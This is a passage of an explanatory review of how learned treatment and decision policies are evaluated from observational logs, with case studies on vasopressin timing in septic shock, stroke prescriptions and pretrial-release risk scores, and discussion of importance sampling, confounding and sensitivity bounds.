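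They then split the data at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of patients and evaluating it on the rest. Unweighted importance sampling gave values whose spread exceeded the possible range of −100 to +100 by many orders of magnitude. The outcome model on its own gave a value of about 70, which was far too high. The doctors' policy scores about 30 and a policy under which nobody died would score about 50, so a score of 70 would require zero deaths and much shorter stays.

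A weighted doubly robust estimate seemed to favor the learned policy over the doctors'. But some of the model's optimistic bias had carried over into that estimate, and the advantage vanished under weighted importance sampling, which did not use a model. The estimates did not even clearly distinguish the doctors' policy from choosing doses at random or never treating anyone, so they are a poor basis for preferring a new policy.

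### How many patients support the OVISS estimate

The problem in OVISS is easier. It has two actions instead of 25, and each patient starts vasopressin at most once. In most hours the doctors wait and the rule recommends waiting, so most ratios are close to 1. Rewards come every hour, so a variant of importance sampling can use the part of a patient's record before the doctors' choice first differs from the rule's, though those hours provide little information about the disputed decision.

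Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated by weighted importance sampling that the rule scored 31 points more than the doctors in the validation data (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The difference was positive in all three external datasets. In the 628 held-out patients from the California hospitals, the difference was 15 points, but the interval ran from −48 to 129, so the rule could be much worse than the doctors.

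The points are hard to convert into lives saved. The study also reports a difference of 29 for mortality alone, which is more than the 20-point penalty for a death, so the mortality component must include something else or use another scale.

The main article gives no effective sample size, but its counts allow a rough estimate. The rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 patients whose doctors also started it at some point, and 338 of them (14%) got it in the recommended hour. If those counts all come from the external datasets, as seems likely from the surrounding figures, then about 510 other patients never got vasopressin and never had it recommended. In total, about 850 of the 10,217 patients (8%) would then have received exactly what the rule advised throughout. The same share of the 628 California patients would be about 50, which helps explain the very wide interval for that group.

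The 338 patients matter most. Suppose doctors have a 3% chance of starting vasopressin each hour. A patient who starts it in the fourth hour, as the rule advises, would have a weight of 1/(0.97³ × 0.03), or about 37. A patient who goes without it for 40 hours, also as the rule advises, would have a weight of 1/0.97⁴⁰, or about 3.4. The 338 would then carry nearly 90% of the total weight. In the real data the chances vary between patients, and those who got vasopressin at a low dose of norepinephrine, when few doctors would start it, would have the largest weights.

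The Bottom Line objects that this kind of evaluation favors clear-cut cases, in which doctor and rule agree, over difficult ones. This is only partly right, because the weights are largest where agreement was least likely, which corrects the imbalance if the log contains the doctors' reasons. If a doctor started vasopressin unusually early for a reason nobody recorded, the weighting magnifies whatever was special about that patient.

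### The odds ratio and the checks for confounding

In a second analysis, Kalimouttou and colleagues used the external datasets to compare hours in which the doctor's action matched the rule with hours in which it did not. They adjusted for differences in recorded condition by weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment received. Matching the rule was associated with lower odds of death in hospital, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91), the figure that drew the most attention. For a group with 40% mortality, this odds ratio would mean a fall to about 35%.

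Murray and colleagues think this is more than one would expect. They cite a meta-analysis of randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs that found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. In the same group, a relative risk of 0.95 would lower mortality from 40% to 38%. The trials did not test the timing the rule recommends, so better timing could account for some of the difference. Confounding could also account for some of it.

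Comparing patients who did and did not get the recommended care tends to exaggerate the benefit of the recommendation. In de Nadal's intensive care unit, 30.6% of patients died when doctors had followed the vasopressin protocol and 52.6% when they had not. After adjustment, departing from the protocol was still associated with 2.27 times the odds of death. It is hard to believe that following a simple dose threshold saves so many lives. A patient who never needs much norepinephrine and never gets vasopressin counts as treated according to protocol, so adherence is partly a sign of milder illness. OVISS is less vulnerable to this error because it adjusted hour by hour and got similar results when the analysis was limited to patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin.

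The log still did not include the source of the infection, when doctors controlled that source, or which antibiotics they gave. Kalimouttou and colleagues ran three checks for the effect of such gaps.

The researchers calculated an E-value of 1.46, meaning that an unmeasured confounder with a fairly modest link to both treatment and death could explain the whole association. They then adjusted for characteristics of the hospital and intensive care unit. In the largest dataset, from Pennsylvania, this gave an odds ratio of 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01.

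In the last check, the researchers looked for effects where there should be none. Matching the rule had no significant association with whether a death fell in an odd or even hour (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This is reassuring about errors in the calculation, but the test could hardly detect confounding by severity, since sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd hours. The researchers also tested a rule that starts everyone on vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock, and again found no association with mortality (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). It is strange to treat that as a rule without effect, because if earlier vasopressin generally saved lives, one would expect some benefit.

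The main result was also sensitive to the settings. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its interval included 1. The result was also not statistically significant with two-hour steps, or when every part of the reward had the same weight. Three simple rules did worse than the doctors, but Murray and colleagues think these were weak baselines. One started vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose was above 0.7, whereas a threshold of 0.25 would be closer to current guidance.

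The analysis also found that patients whose treatment matched the rule had less than half the odds of needing a machine to replace kidney function (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk of renal replacement therapy*, a 2026 study of patients with cirrhosis in two of the same databases, did not find this association. Its pooled odds ratio for starting vasopressin within six hours was 1.30 (interval 0.84 to 2.01). Cirrhosis has its own effects on the kidneys, so both results could be right, but an effect as large as an odds ratio of 0.47 would be surprising.

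### Misaligned time steps

All these calculations assume that the log lists events in the right order. Dividing a stay into equal time steps can lose that order, because the measurements grouped into one hour can include some taken before a decision and some taken after it.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies that applied reinforcement learning to health records. Of these, 43 converted the data into regular time steps, which are often four hours long in sepsis research. Only three tested their system in a prospective trial with people, and 45 relied entirely on old records.

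The two common ways of pairing measurements with actions each have a fault. If both come from the same time step, some of the measurements may already reflect the action. If the measurements come from the step before, the event that prompted the action can be missing from them and appear only afterwards, as though the action had caused it.

Frost and colleagues measured how common the second error is in intensive care patients on insulin infusions. They found each case in which a change of insulin dose followed a glucose measurement. Dividing the records into fixed time steps reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of these pairs. The share was already high with one-hour steps and grew with longer ones.

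They then trained algorithms on simulated diabetes patients, where they could test the advice by following it. Algorithms trained on the original irregular timings outperformed the simulated doctor who had produced the data, but all those trained on four-hour steps did worse. Off-policy evaluation on the same four-hour or two-hour data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the algorithms achieved. The evaluation method was fitted Q-evaluation, which differs from the one in OVISS. The simulator also has few measurements, which may exaggerate the damage. But any method that takes its situations and actions from misaligned data will evaluate the wrong decisions.

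OVISS is at least partly exposed to this problem. Its one-hour steps are better than four-hour steps, and in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) also got their best and most stable results with steps of one or two hours. But vasopressin and norepinephrine act within minutes. OVISS averaged the values in each hour, and the main article does not say whether a step's measurements were taken before the decision.

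A doctor might start vasopressin at 10:30, with norepinephrine at 0.40. If it works and a nurse lowers the norepinephrine to 0.20 for the rest of the hour, the average for the hour is 0.30. An algorithm that treats this average as the dose at the time of the decision learns that starting vasopressin at 0.30 leads to good results, even though the average is partly a result of the vasopressin working. This error would favor a rule that starts vasopressin at lower doses of norepinephrine, as the OVISS rule does.

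Using measurements from the previous hour can instead make early vasopressin look worse than it is. Suppose norepinephrine was at 0.10 until 10:00, the patient then got worse, and the dose reached 0.40 before the doctor added vasopressin at 10:30. The log would show vasopressin starting at 0.10, followed by a sharp deterioration, so it would look harmful at low norepinephrine doses. Both arrangements make doctors seem to have acted on a lower dose than they did, but only the first would help explain why the rule favors early vasopressin. The result was no longer significant with two-hour steps, which is compatible with a timing error but could also mean that two-hour steps are too coarse to capture a real benefit.

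### Replies and trials

Some doctors read OVISS as support for what they already did. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study shows that outcomes are better when vasopressin starts earlier, but not that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Her claim about earlier vasopressin goes beyond the evidence, because OVISS tested agreement with a particular rule and found no benefit from a fixed early start.

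The critics do not oppose the approach. Hrishee Vaidya, who wrote The Bottom Line's appraisal, wants a trial in which a person checks the advice, preferably after the developers have updated the algorithm. Vaidya also worked on the study of time steps, so the two criticisms are not independent. Murray and colleagues praise the vasopressin study's external testing and many sensitivity analyses, but regard it as a source of hypotheses.

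A large randomized trial has tested one such hypothesis, that vasopressin should start sooner. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe the trial, VASSPR, in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. Each of 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated monthly between two thresholds for recommending vasopressin, a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 and one of 0.4, or the equivalent in similar drugs. The OVISS rule's median of 0.20 and the doctors' median of 0.37 both fall between these thresholds. Orders in the computer system prompted staff to use that month's threshold, but doctors could depart from it. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

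In October 2026, Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* reported results that appear to be from this trial. Among 3,959 patients in 13 American hospitals, starting vasopressin early improved neither survival nor recovery compared with starting it later.

This counts against the simple lesson that many readers took from OVISS, but the trial could have failed to detect a smaller benefit. Peltan and colleagues expected about 70% of patients to reach a dose of 0.1, and 40% of those patients to die under the later strategy. If an odds ratio of 0.81 applied to them, mortality across the whole trial would fall by about 3.5 percentage points. A trial with 3,959 patients would have roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting that difference, and somewhat less if doctors often ignored the threshold.

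The trial also did not test the OVISS rule itself, which varies the timing with each patient's condition. The rule could in principle help by identifying the patients who benefit, even if starting everyone earlier does nothing. VASST, an earlier randomized trial, found weak signs of a benefit from vasopressin in less severe shock, although the difference between its subgroups could easily be due to chance.

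A smaller study, CASPER-Pilot, is testing whether researchers can use decision support to run the experiment. MediFind's *Clinical Decision Support Assistance to Randomize Patients to Early or Late Adjunctive* lists it as recruiting. Software within Epic's record system randomly assigns patients with septic shock to early or standard vasopressin, and the researchers will measure whether the two groups start vasopressin at different doses of norepinephrine. The same method could compare the OVISS rule with a fixed threshold. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the OVISS researchers plan to use their model in clinical settings and then expand nationally. If they randomize who gets its advice during the first stage, they will not have to rely on the 338 patients whom doctors happened to treat at the recommended hour.

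## Stroke prescriptions: an apparent improvement produced by confounding

When even fewer patients received treatment that matched the advice than in the vasopressin study, analysts can use a model of outcomes instead of reweighting the log. Rhee (2026) did this in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* for drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. The learned policy looked better at first, but its advantage almost disappeared once Rhee removed the patients' initial prognosis from the outcome.

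### The registry and the learned policy

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks blood flow to part of the brain. To prevent another stroke, doctors prescribe antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, or anticoagulants, which suit patients with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. Many patients also get a statin to lower cholesterol. Guidelines leave some choices open, such as how soon to start an anticoagulant after a large stroke.

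Rhee used a registry from 20 large South Korean hospitals and studied 44,894 patients admitted since April 2018, when a national guideline changed. Their prescriptions fell into six categories:

| Treatment | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Two antiplatelet drugs | 58.9% |
| Anticoagulant and statin | 16.2% |
| Antiplatelet drug and statin | 15.1% |
| None of these drugs | 5.6% |
| Anticoagulant alone | 2.5% |
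| One antiplatelet drug alone | 1.7% |

Each patient's record had two decisions, one soon after the stroke and one at discharge, with 421 features describing the patient. The reward was mainly disability after three months on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee divided the score by six and made it negative, so each point of disability lowered the reward by 0.167. Death carried an extra penalty, and near-complete recovery added a small bonus.

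Rhee tried five families of learning algorithms. One imitates doctors, three estimate the value of each treatment while discouraging choices that are rare in the log, and one predicts treatments from sequences of past events. In a first comparison, none did better than the doctors. For the main analysis, Rhee used one of the five, conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of treatments that doctors seldom gave to similar patients.

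Importance sampling was useless for judging the result because the effective sample size was only 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, far below the 10% minimum in a common rule of thumb. It was this small mainly because the learned policy recommended an anticoagulant alone much more often than doctors prescribed it. The largest weight was about 10¹⁵, and with only two decisions per patient, the model of doctors' behavior must have given at least one recorded prescription a probability below one in 30 million. Doctors are not that predictable, so overconfidence in that model probably made the problem worse.

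### How fitted Q-evaluation works

Rhee relied instead on fitted Q-evaluation, which works backward from the last decision to predict how patients would fare under a fixed policy. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, write out the procedure. With two decisions, it has four steps:

1. Fit a model Q₂(s₂, a₂) that predicts the final reward from the patient's condition at discharge and the treatment the doctor chose.
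2. For each patient, use this model to predict the reward under every available treatment. Average the predictions according to how often the target policy would choose each one: V₂(s₂) = Σₐ π(a|s₂) · Q₂(s₂, a).
3. Fit a model Q₁(s₁, a₁) that predicts r₁ + γ · V₂(s₂) from the patient's condition and treatment at the first decision. Here r₁ is any reward received before discharge, and γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in Rhee's study.
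4. Average Q₁ over the target policy's choices in the same way, and then over all patients.

The result is the target policy's estimated value. Repeating the procedure for the doctors' policy and subtracting the result gives the estimated improvement. The procedure resembles the fitted Q-iteration that produced the vasopressin rule, but averages over a fixed policy's choices instead of taking the maximum.

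Reading the policy's value from the Q estimates that produced it is a shortcut that gives too high a value, because the policy picks the treatment with the highest estimate, which is often the one with the largest error in its favor. Suppose all six treatments are equally good and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest estimate will then exceed the true value by about 0.13 on average. A separately fitted model makes different errors, which are less likely to favor the chosen treatment.

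Across about 450 training runs, the shortcut gave values 5 to 131 times as high as fitted Q-evaluation did. Fitted Q-evaluation is itself an estimate, and the ratio can become very large when that estimate is close to zero. Still, the direction of the difference is well supported. Rhee cites earlier work in which fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.89), while the shortcut's correlation was below 0.3.

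Fitted Q-evaluation cannot make up for missing support. Few patients received an anticoagulant alone, so the model had to extrapolate to the rest. As a check, Rhee computed a doubly robust estimate with the weights capped at 10. It differed from the fitted Q-evaluation estimate by 0.055, about eight times the improvement the study first reported.

### Removing prognosis from the reward

With the standard reward, the learned policy appeared slightly better than the doctors. Rhee then added a penalty of 0.2 for patients whose score on a neurological examination worsened by at least four points within 72 hours. This made the result look much stronger (p = 0.0002).

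| Reward | Estimated improvement over doctors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| With the deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Three-month disability, minus prognosis | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Disability and deterioration, both minus prognosis | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |

Even +0.0101 corresponds to only about 0.06 points of disability, whereas Rhee takes one full point as the smallest difference that matters to patients. The intervals come from 15 training runs on overlapping sets of patients, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

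To remove the effect of prognosis, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 features that did not include treatment. The model explained 70% of the variation. The new reward was the predicted disability score minus the actual score, divided by six. A patient with a predicted score of 4 who ends at 3 gets +0.17, while one with a predicted score of 1 who ends at 2 gets −0.17. Under the standard reward, the second patient had the better result. In 35,744 patients, the same adjustment to disability after one year reduced the estimate from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

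An invented example shows how prognosis can create a false improvement. Suppose half of patients have mild strokes, with an average reward of −0.1, and half have severe strokes, averaging −0.6. The choice between drugs A and B does not affect the reward, but doctors give A to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones. Patients on A then average −0.2 and patients on B average −0.5. A model that does not fully account for severity will attribute some of that gap to the choice of drug. Subtracting the expected reward for each patient's severity removes the gap.

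Rhee calls this "reward-embedded confounding" and treats it as separate from confounding through the choice of treatment, but the two are hard to separate. Subtracting a patient's prognosis lowers the reward by the same amount under every policy, so the difference between two given policies should not change if the evaluation model has adjusted properly for severity. The fall in the estimate therefore suggests that the model had not, either because it fitted severity poorly or because its 421 features left out information contained in the 743. Other changes may also have contributed, since the new reward drops the separate terms for death and near-complete recovery, and Rhee appears to have trained a new policy for each reward.

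### The two-by-two experiment

To find out which part of the reward mattered, Rhee removed prognosis from the final outcome, from the deterioration penalty, from both, or from neither. The estimated improvements were:

| | Actual disability | Disability minus prognosis |
|---|---|---|
| Actual deterioration | +0.0101 | −0.0065 |
| Deterioration minus prognosis | about +0.006 | +0.0025 |

The lower left figure is calculated from the average effects Rhee reports. Removing prognosis from the final outcome lowers the estimate by 0.0167 in the first row and by about 0.0035 in the second. So the final outcome was the main source of the apparent improvement, and the penalty amplified it, presumably because severe strokes lead to both early deterioration and later disability.

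Rhee reports that the final outcome accounts for 218.6% of the fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025. The percentage exceeds 100 because changing the final outcome alone lowers the estimate to −0.0065. This is significantly below zero, so the policy looks worse than the doctors on this reward. If the adjustment had only removed a false advantage from a harmless policy, the estimate should have stopped near zero. The experiment shows that the result depends heavily on the reward, but it does not isolate how much confounding each part of the reward contained.

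### Why an E-value of 18.37 gave false comfort

Before removing prognosis, Rhee checked the result for unmeasured confounding with an E-value. This is the smallest association, as a risk ratio, that an unmeasured confounder would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away a finding. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula:

E = RR + √(RR · (RR − 1))

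RR is the observed risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. For a common outcome, analysts approximate the risk ratio with the square root of the odds ratio. The vasopressin study's odds ratio of 0.81 gives an approximate risk ratio of 0.90, which inverts to 1.11 and gives the study's reported E-value of 1.46.

Policy values are not risks, so Rhee calculated the E-value by first converting the improvement of +0.0101 into a risk ratio, dividing it by its standard error and taking the exponential. The resulting E-value of 18.37 reflects how consistent the estimate was across training runs more than how large it was, so it does not show that only an implausibly strong confounder could explain the improvement. Under a less cautious assumption about how many of the runs were independent, the same improvement has an E-value of 302. Even the final estimate of +0.0025, which is indistinguishable from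 no effect, has an E-value of 2.65, well above the vasopressin study's.

A common conversion for continuous outcomes is RR ≈ exp(0.91 × d), where RR is the risk ratio and d is the difference in standard deviations. *Intervention–analog association between traditional Chinese medicine syndrome load and lipid/C-reactive protein biomarkers* uses it for blood tests. Disability in the stroke registry had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, or 0.28 on the reward scale. The improvement is therefore about 0.036 standard deviations, which gives a risk ratio of 1.03 and an E-value of roughly 1.2, so a weak confounder could explain it. Rhee acknowledges that the study's conversion is non-standard and probably gives values that are too high.

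Even a better conversion would not have tested for the problem Rhee found, which involved severity, a factor the registry recorded. An E-value concerns only unrecorded factors, and its calculation rests on the assumption that the analysis has adjusted correctly for the recorded ones.

### Limits of the stroke study

Removing prognosis can also remove real treatment effects. Doctors' choices are partly predictable from a patient's features, so a model that predicts disability from those features also learns some of the effect of the treatment that usually accompanies them. Rhee added known statin effects to synthetic outcomes and recovered about three quarters of each effect. In a separate calculation, the loss was at most 27%. Correcting for a 27% loss raises the estimate from +0.0033 to only +0.0045. However, the 27% figure assumes that statins affect everyone equally, and the loss could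 be different for anticoagulants. Rhee therefore presents the method as a stress test, not as a measure of treatment benefit.

The study covers one registry of hospitals that follow guidelines closely. More than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation already got anticoagulants, which left little room for improvement. A sequential method also had little to learn, since 414 of the 421 features barely changed between the two decisions.

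Three-month disability is a weak measure of drugs whose main purpose is to prevent another stroke. Rhee therefore analyzed recurrence directly in 32,583 patients and found no significant reduction in ischemic strokes from statins, dual antiplatelet treatment or anticoagulants. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, those on anticoagulants had a recurrence rate one percentage point higher after adjustment, although randomized trials have long shown that anticoagulants prevent strokes in such patients. Rhee attributes the reversal to confounding, noting that the patients who got the drugs had more severe strokes and that the comparison group had only 527 people. Confounding that could reverse a known benefit could also have hidden a real advantage of the learned policy.

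### Putting a range on the effect of an unmeasured confounder

One way around an unmeasured confounder is to find an instrument, something that changes the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. Rhee tried each hospital's rate of prescribing anticoagulants as an instrument. It predicted treatment well, but patients at high-prescribing and low-prescribing hospitals differed significantly on 10 of 28 characteristics, so their outcomes could differ for reasons other than treatment. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) combine instruments with other indirect evidence about the confounder, drawn from several datasets. Their method works in numerical experiments, but it needs data that many hospitals lack.

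Without such data, the analyst is left with the range of results that an assumed limit on the confounder's strength allows. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, express the limit with a parameter Γ (gamma). Take two patients with identical records who differ in some unrecorded factor, u for one and u′ for the other. The odds that a doctor chooses action a over action a′ may differ between them by at most a factor of Γ:

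[b(a|s, u) / b(a′|s, u)] ÷ [b(a|s, u′) / b(a′|s, u′)] ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, the unrecorded factor does not affect treatment. If Γ is 2 and a doctor has a 50% chance of treating one patient, the chance of treating the other must be between 33% and 67%.

In the high-risk group from the first example, doctors treated 900 patients, of whom 5% died, and left 100 untreated, of whom 30% died. The hospital then withdrew treatment from 800 of the 900. The risk for these 800 without treatment is unknown, but under the limit, their odds of dying untreated can differ from those of the 100 untreated patients by at most a factor of Γ. The odds for the 100 are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If Γ = 2, the odds for the 800 could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.86, which is a risk of 17.6% to 46.2%.

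| Γ | Risk without treatment among the 900 | Group mortality under the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 17.6% to 46.2% | 17.6% to 40.4% |
| 5 | 7.9% to 68.2% | 9.8% to 58.0% |
| 10 | 4.1% to 81.1% | 6.8% to 68.4% |

Mortality was 7.5% before the advice. With Γ at 5, the hospital cannot say how many deaths the advice would cause, but every mortality rate in the range is above 7.5%, so it should reject the advice. With Γ at 10, the range includes rates above 7.5% and slightly below it. A range is too wide to act on if it includes the result of current practice and experts find that value of Γ plausible.

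*Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026) suggests raising Γ from 1 until the range for a comparison includes the possibility of no difference, which happens here at about 8. Namkoong and colleagues call this point the design sensitivity, and recommend asking the doctors who made the decisions how large Γ could be. Because of sampling error, the true mortality of untreated patients like the 100 could be lower than estimated. If it were 21%, the lower end of its confidence interval, the design sensitivity would fall to about 5.

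The ranges widen quickly when an unrecorded factor can influence many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which treatment has no effect. Half of patients have a hidden trait that guarantees a good outcome and makes treatment somewhat more likely at each step. With Γ = 2 and ten decisions, 97% of the patients treated every time do well, compared with 3% of those never treated. More data would not remove this apparent benefit. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), ranges that allow for confounding at every decision stop being informative when Γ is only about 1.5.

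Namkoong and colleagues get useful ranges by assuming that the confounder affects only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics when a patient with sepsis arrives. In a simulation, their method could still identify the better of two policies up to a Γ of 5.6, while a cruder calculation failed to do so at 1.75. The assumption is reasonable if staff follow a protocol after the first decision, but it would be hard to defend for vasopressin, which doctors reconsider every hour.

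A developer can also choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) tested this approach on a randomized trial of aspirin for stroke, after creating confounding by deleting some patients according to their blood pressure and treatment. Its method learned a better policy than earlier methods, and the result held for different values of Γ. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) used the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a clinical trial side by side. Policies learned from the observational data by ordinary methods were harmful when judged against the trial, while the worst-case method could improve on the baseline. Both studies had trial data to check their policies against, but a hospital with only a log of past treatments has no such check.

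None of these limits can replace support. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) points out that a closely related standard model does not allow for patients whom doctors would always, or never, treat.

### Covariate-balance checks

Analysts can at least test whether reweighting has removed the recorded differences between patients who got different treatments. If the model of doctors' behavior is right, the reweighted groups should be similar in age, blood pressure and every other recorded characteristic. Epidemiologists routinely check this covariate balance, but reinforcement learning researchers seldom do.

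*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied the check to the AI Clinician's sepsis problem, with up to 18 steps per patient. On test data, the weights improved balance for only the first two steps, or the first four when only the five levels of fluid dose were considered. With all 25 combinations of doses, there are 15,625 possible treatment sequences after three steps, so very few patients share one. The lack of improvement at later steps could therefore come from confounding, a poor model of doctors' behavior, or too little data.

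Capping large weights and dividing weights by their total, two common ways of stabilizing them, both made balance appear to improve throughout. Suppose each recorded treatment had a chance of about 0.2 and the cap is 100. After five steps, nearly every uncapped weight would be in the thousands, so every patient gets a weight of 100 and the comparison is the same as with no weights. Spear and colleagues show that dividing by the total has a similar effect once few patients remain in each sequence.

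The paper presents this as a test for hidden confounding, but the check can compare only recorded characteristics. The weights could balance all of these even if the patients whom doctors treated looked much sicker at the bedside than the untreated patients.

### Confounders missing only when the model advises

Some confounders are in the log but unavailable when the system gives advice. A doctor's notes may arrive too late, for instance, or the law may forbid the system from using a patient's income. Kim and colleagues call these runtime confounders. Developers often delete these variables from the data before training, which turns measured confounders into unmeasured ones.

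In the two-group example, suppose the system cannot know which group a patient belongs to. If the developers delete the group column from the records, they see 4.9% mortality among the 1,000 treated patients and 12% among the 1,000 untreated, and conclude that treatment saves about 7 lives per 100. If they keep the column for the evaluation, they can give each untreated high-risk patient a weight of 10 and each untreated ordinary patient a weight of 1.11. They would then estimate mortality at 20% if nobody were treated and 4.5% if everyone were, which means treatment saves more than 15 lives per 100.

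The general rule is to let the target policy use only what will be available, while the model of doctors' behavior uses everything in the log:

weight = π(a | available information) / b(a | all recorded information)

In simulations by Kim and colleagues, deleting the confounders led to worse policies as confounding grew, and to confidence intervals that often missed the policies' true values.

They also propose a test of whether a missing variable is worth collecting. Developers use half of the log to train one policy with the variable and one without it, then compare their estimated values on the other half. In an Alzheimer's disease simulator, using the confounders only in training made little difference. Making the disease subtype available at the time of advice raised the policy's value by 6.05, while the other five withheld variables, including a standard memory test, changed it by no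 more than 0.14.

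## Pretrial release: learning from a fixed rule that leaves no comparison cases

In the medical cases, doctors treated similar patients differently, so the logs usually contained similar patients whose treatments could be compared. A fixed rule gives everyone in the same situation the same recommendation, so its log contains no such comparisons. Many American courts have logs of this kind because their judges receive recommendations from a published formula on whether to release people awaiting trial.

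Soon after an arrest, a judge or other court officer decides whether the person may go home on a promise to return or must first deposit money with the court (cash bail). People who can't pay stay in jail, although the law presumes them innocent. Some of those who go home miss their hearings or commit new crimes.

### Two gaps in court records

Court records show whether defendants missed a hearing only if they were released. If judges hold the defendants who seem most likely to flee, nobody learns how many would have returned for their hearings. This is the selective labels problem, in which decision-makers' choices determine which outcomes are observed. The pneumonia records had the same gap, since they contained no patients treated at home. The gap is less obvious with cash bail because some people pay and are released. The records show how those people behaved after paying, but not how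 they would have behaved if released without bail.

The formula creates the second gap because it gives everyone with the same score the same recommendation, so the probability b of a recommendation is always 1 or 0. Testing a changed recommendation by importance sampling would mean dividing by zero, and collecting more cases would not help.

One advantage of a fixed rule is that analysts know everything that went into each recommendation, so no unmeasured confounder can have influenced it. Judges often overrule the formula, so people with the same score get different decisions. This provides comparison cases, but the judges may have had reasons that the records omit.

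### The Public Safety Assessment

The formula is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed with funding from the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures. It uses age, the current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. It scores the risk of missing a hearing and the risk of new criminal activity from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for the risk of new violent crime.

A total of 4 or more points triggers the flag. A current violent offense counts for 2 points, or 3 if the person is 20 or younger. A pending charge and a prior conviction each add 1. One or two prior violent convictions add 1 more, and three or more add 2 more. For example, a 30-year-old arrested for a violent offense, with a pending charge and one prior nonviolent conviction, has exactly 4 points.

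Each jurisdiction then converts the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the flag or a score of 5 or 6 on either scale automatically led to a recommendation of cash bail, which the judge was free to ignore.

### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County showed the PSA and its recommendation to the court in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that decisions moved modestly toward the recommendations. The shift is visible among people who scored 5 for new criminal activity:

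| Decision | PSA shown | PSA withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Release without bail | 45% | 58% |
| Bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher bail | 25% | 23% |

Danser and colleagues found no significant difference in new criminal activity, which occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. They also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail or racial disparities.

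They suggest two likely reasons. One is that the PSA predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed hearings at surprisingly similar rates. But that comparison includes only people who spent at least a day out of jail, so selective labels could have distorted it. If judges held the high scorers who looked most likely to flee, the high scorers they released would seem safer than high scorers as a whole.

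The other is that bail rarely changes behavior. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would offend or miss a hearing without bail but not with it. If the same is true of people with a score of 5, moving 13% of them from release to bail would prevent misconduct by fewer than 1 in 100 of everyone with that score. No trial of this size could detect such a small effect.

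The design may also have hidden some of the PSA's influence. The same officials decided cases with and without it, so they could have learned its logic and applied it to both. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the trial's data to simulate how other ways of assigning cases could change the estimated effect on decisions. Still, a small effect would be consistent with *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on such tools, which concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

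According to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the county planned to provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. This change came before the final results and ended the comparison with hearings where nobody saw the PSA.

### Measuring errors that nobody can see

Judging a decision only by new arrests ignores the harm of needless bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) therefore count two kinds of error in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* A judge can release without bail someone who then offends or misses a hearing, or set bail for someone who would have done neither without it. The records never show the second error in an individual case, but the trial can show whether it became more common.

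Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 people. Without the PSA, judges release 750 without bail, and 600 of them behave well. With the PSA, judges release 700 without bail, and 570 behave well. Random assignment gives each half about the same number of people who would behave well if released without bail, say N. Needless bail therefore affects N − 600 people without the PSA and N − 570 with it. N is unknown, but the PSA adds 30 cases of needless bail whatever N is. The number of people who misbehave after release falls by 20, from 150 to 130, so the PSA causes 10 more errors overall.

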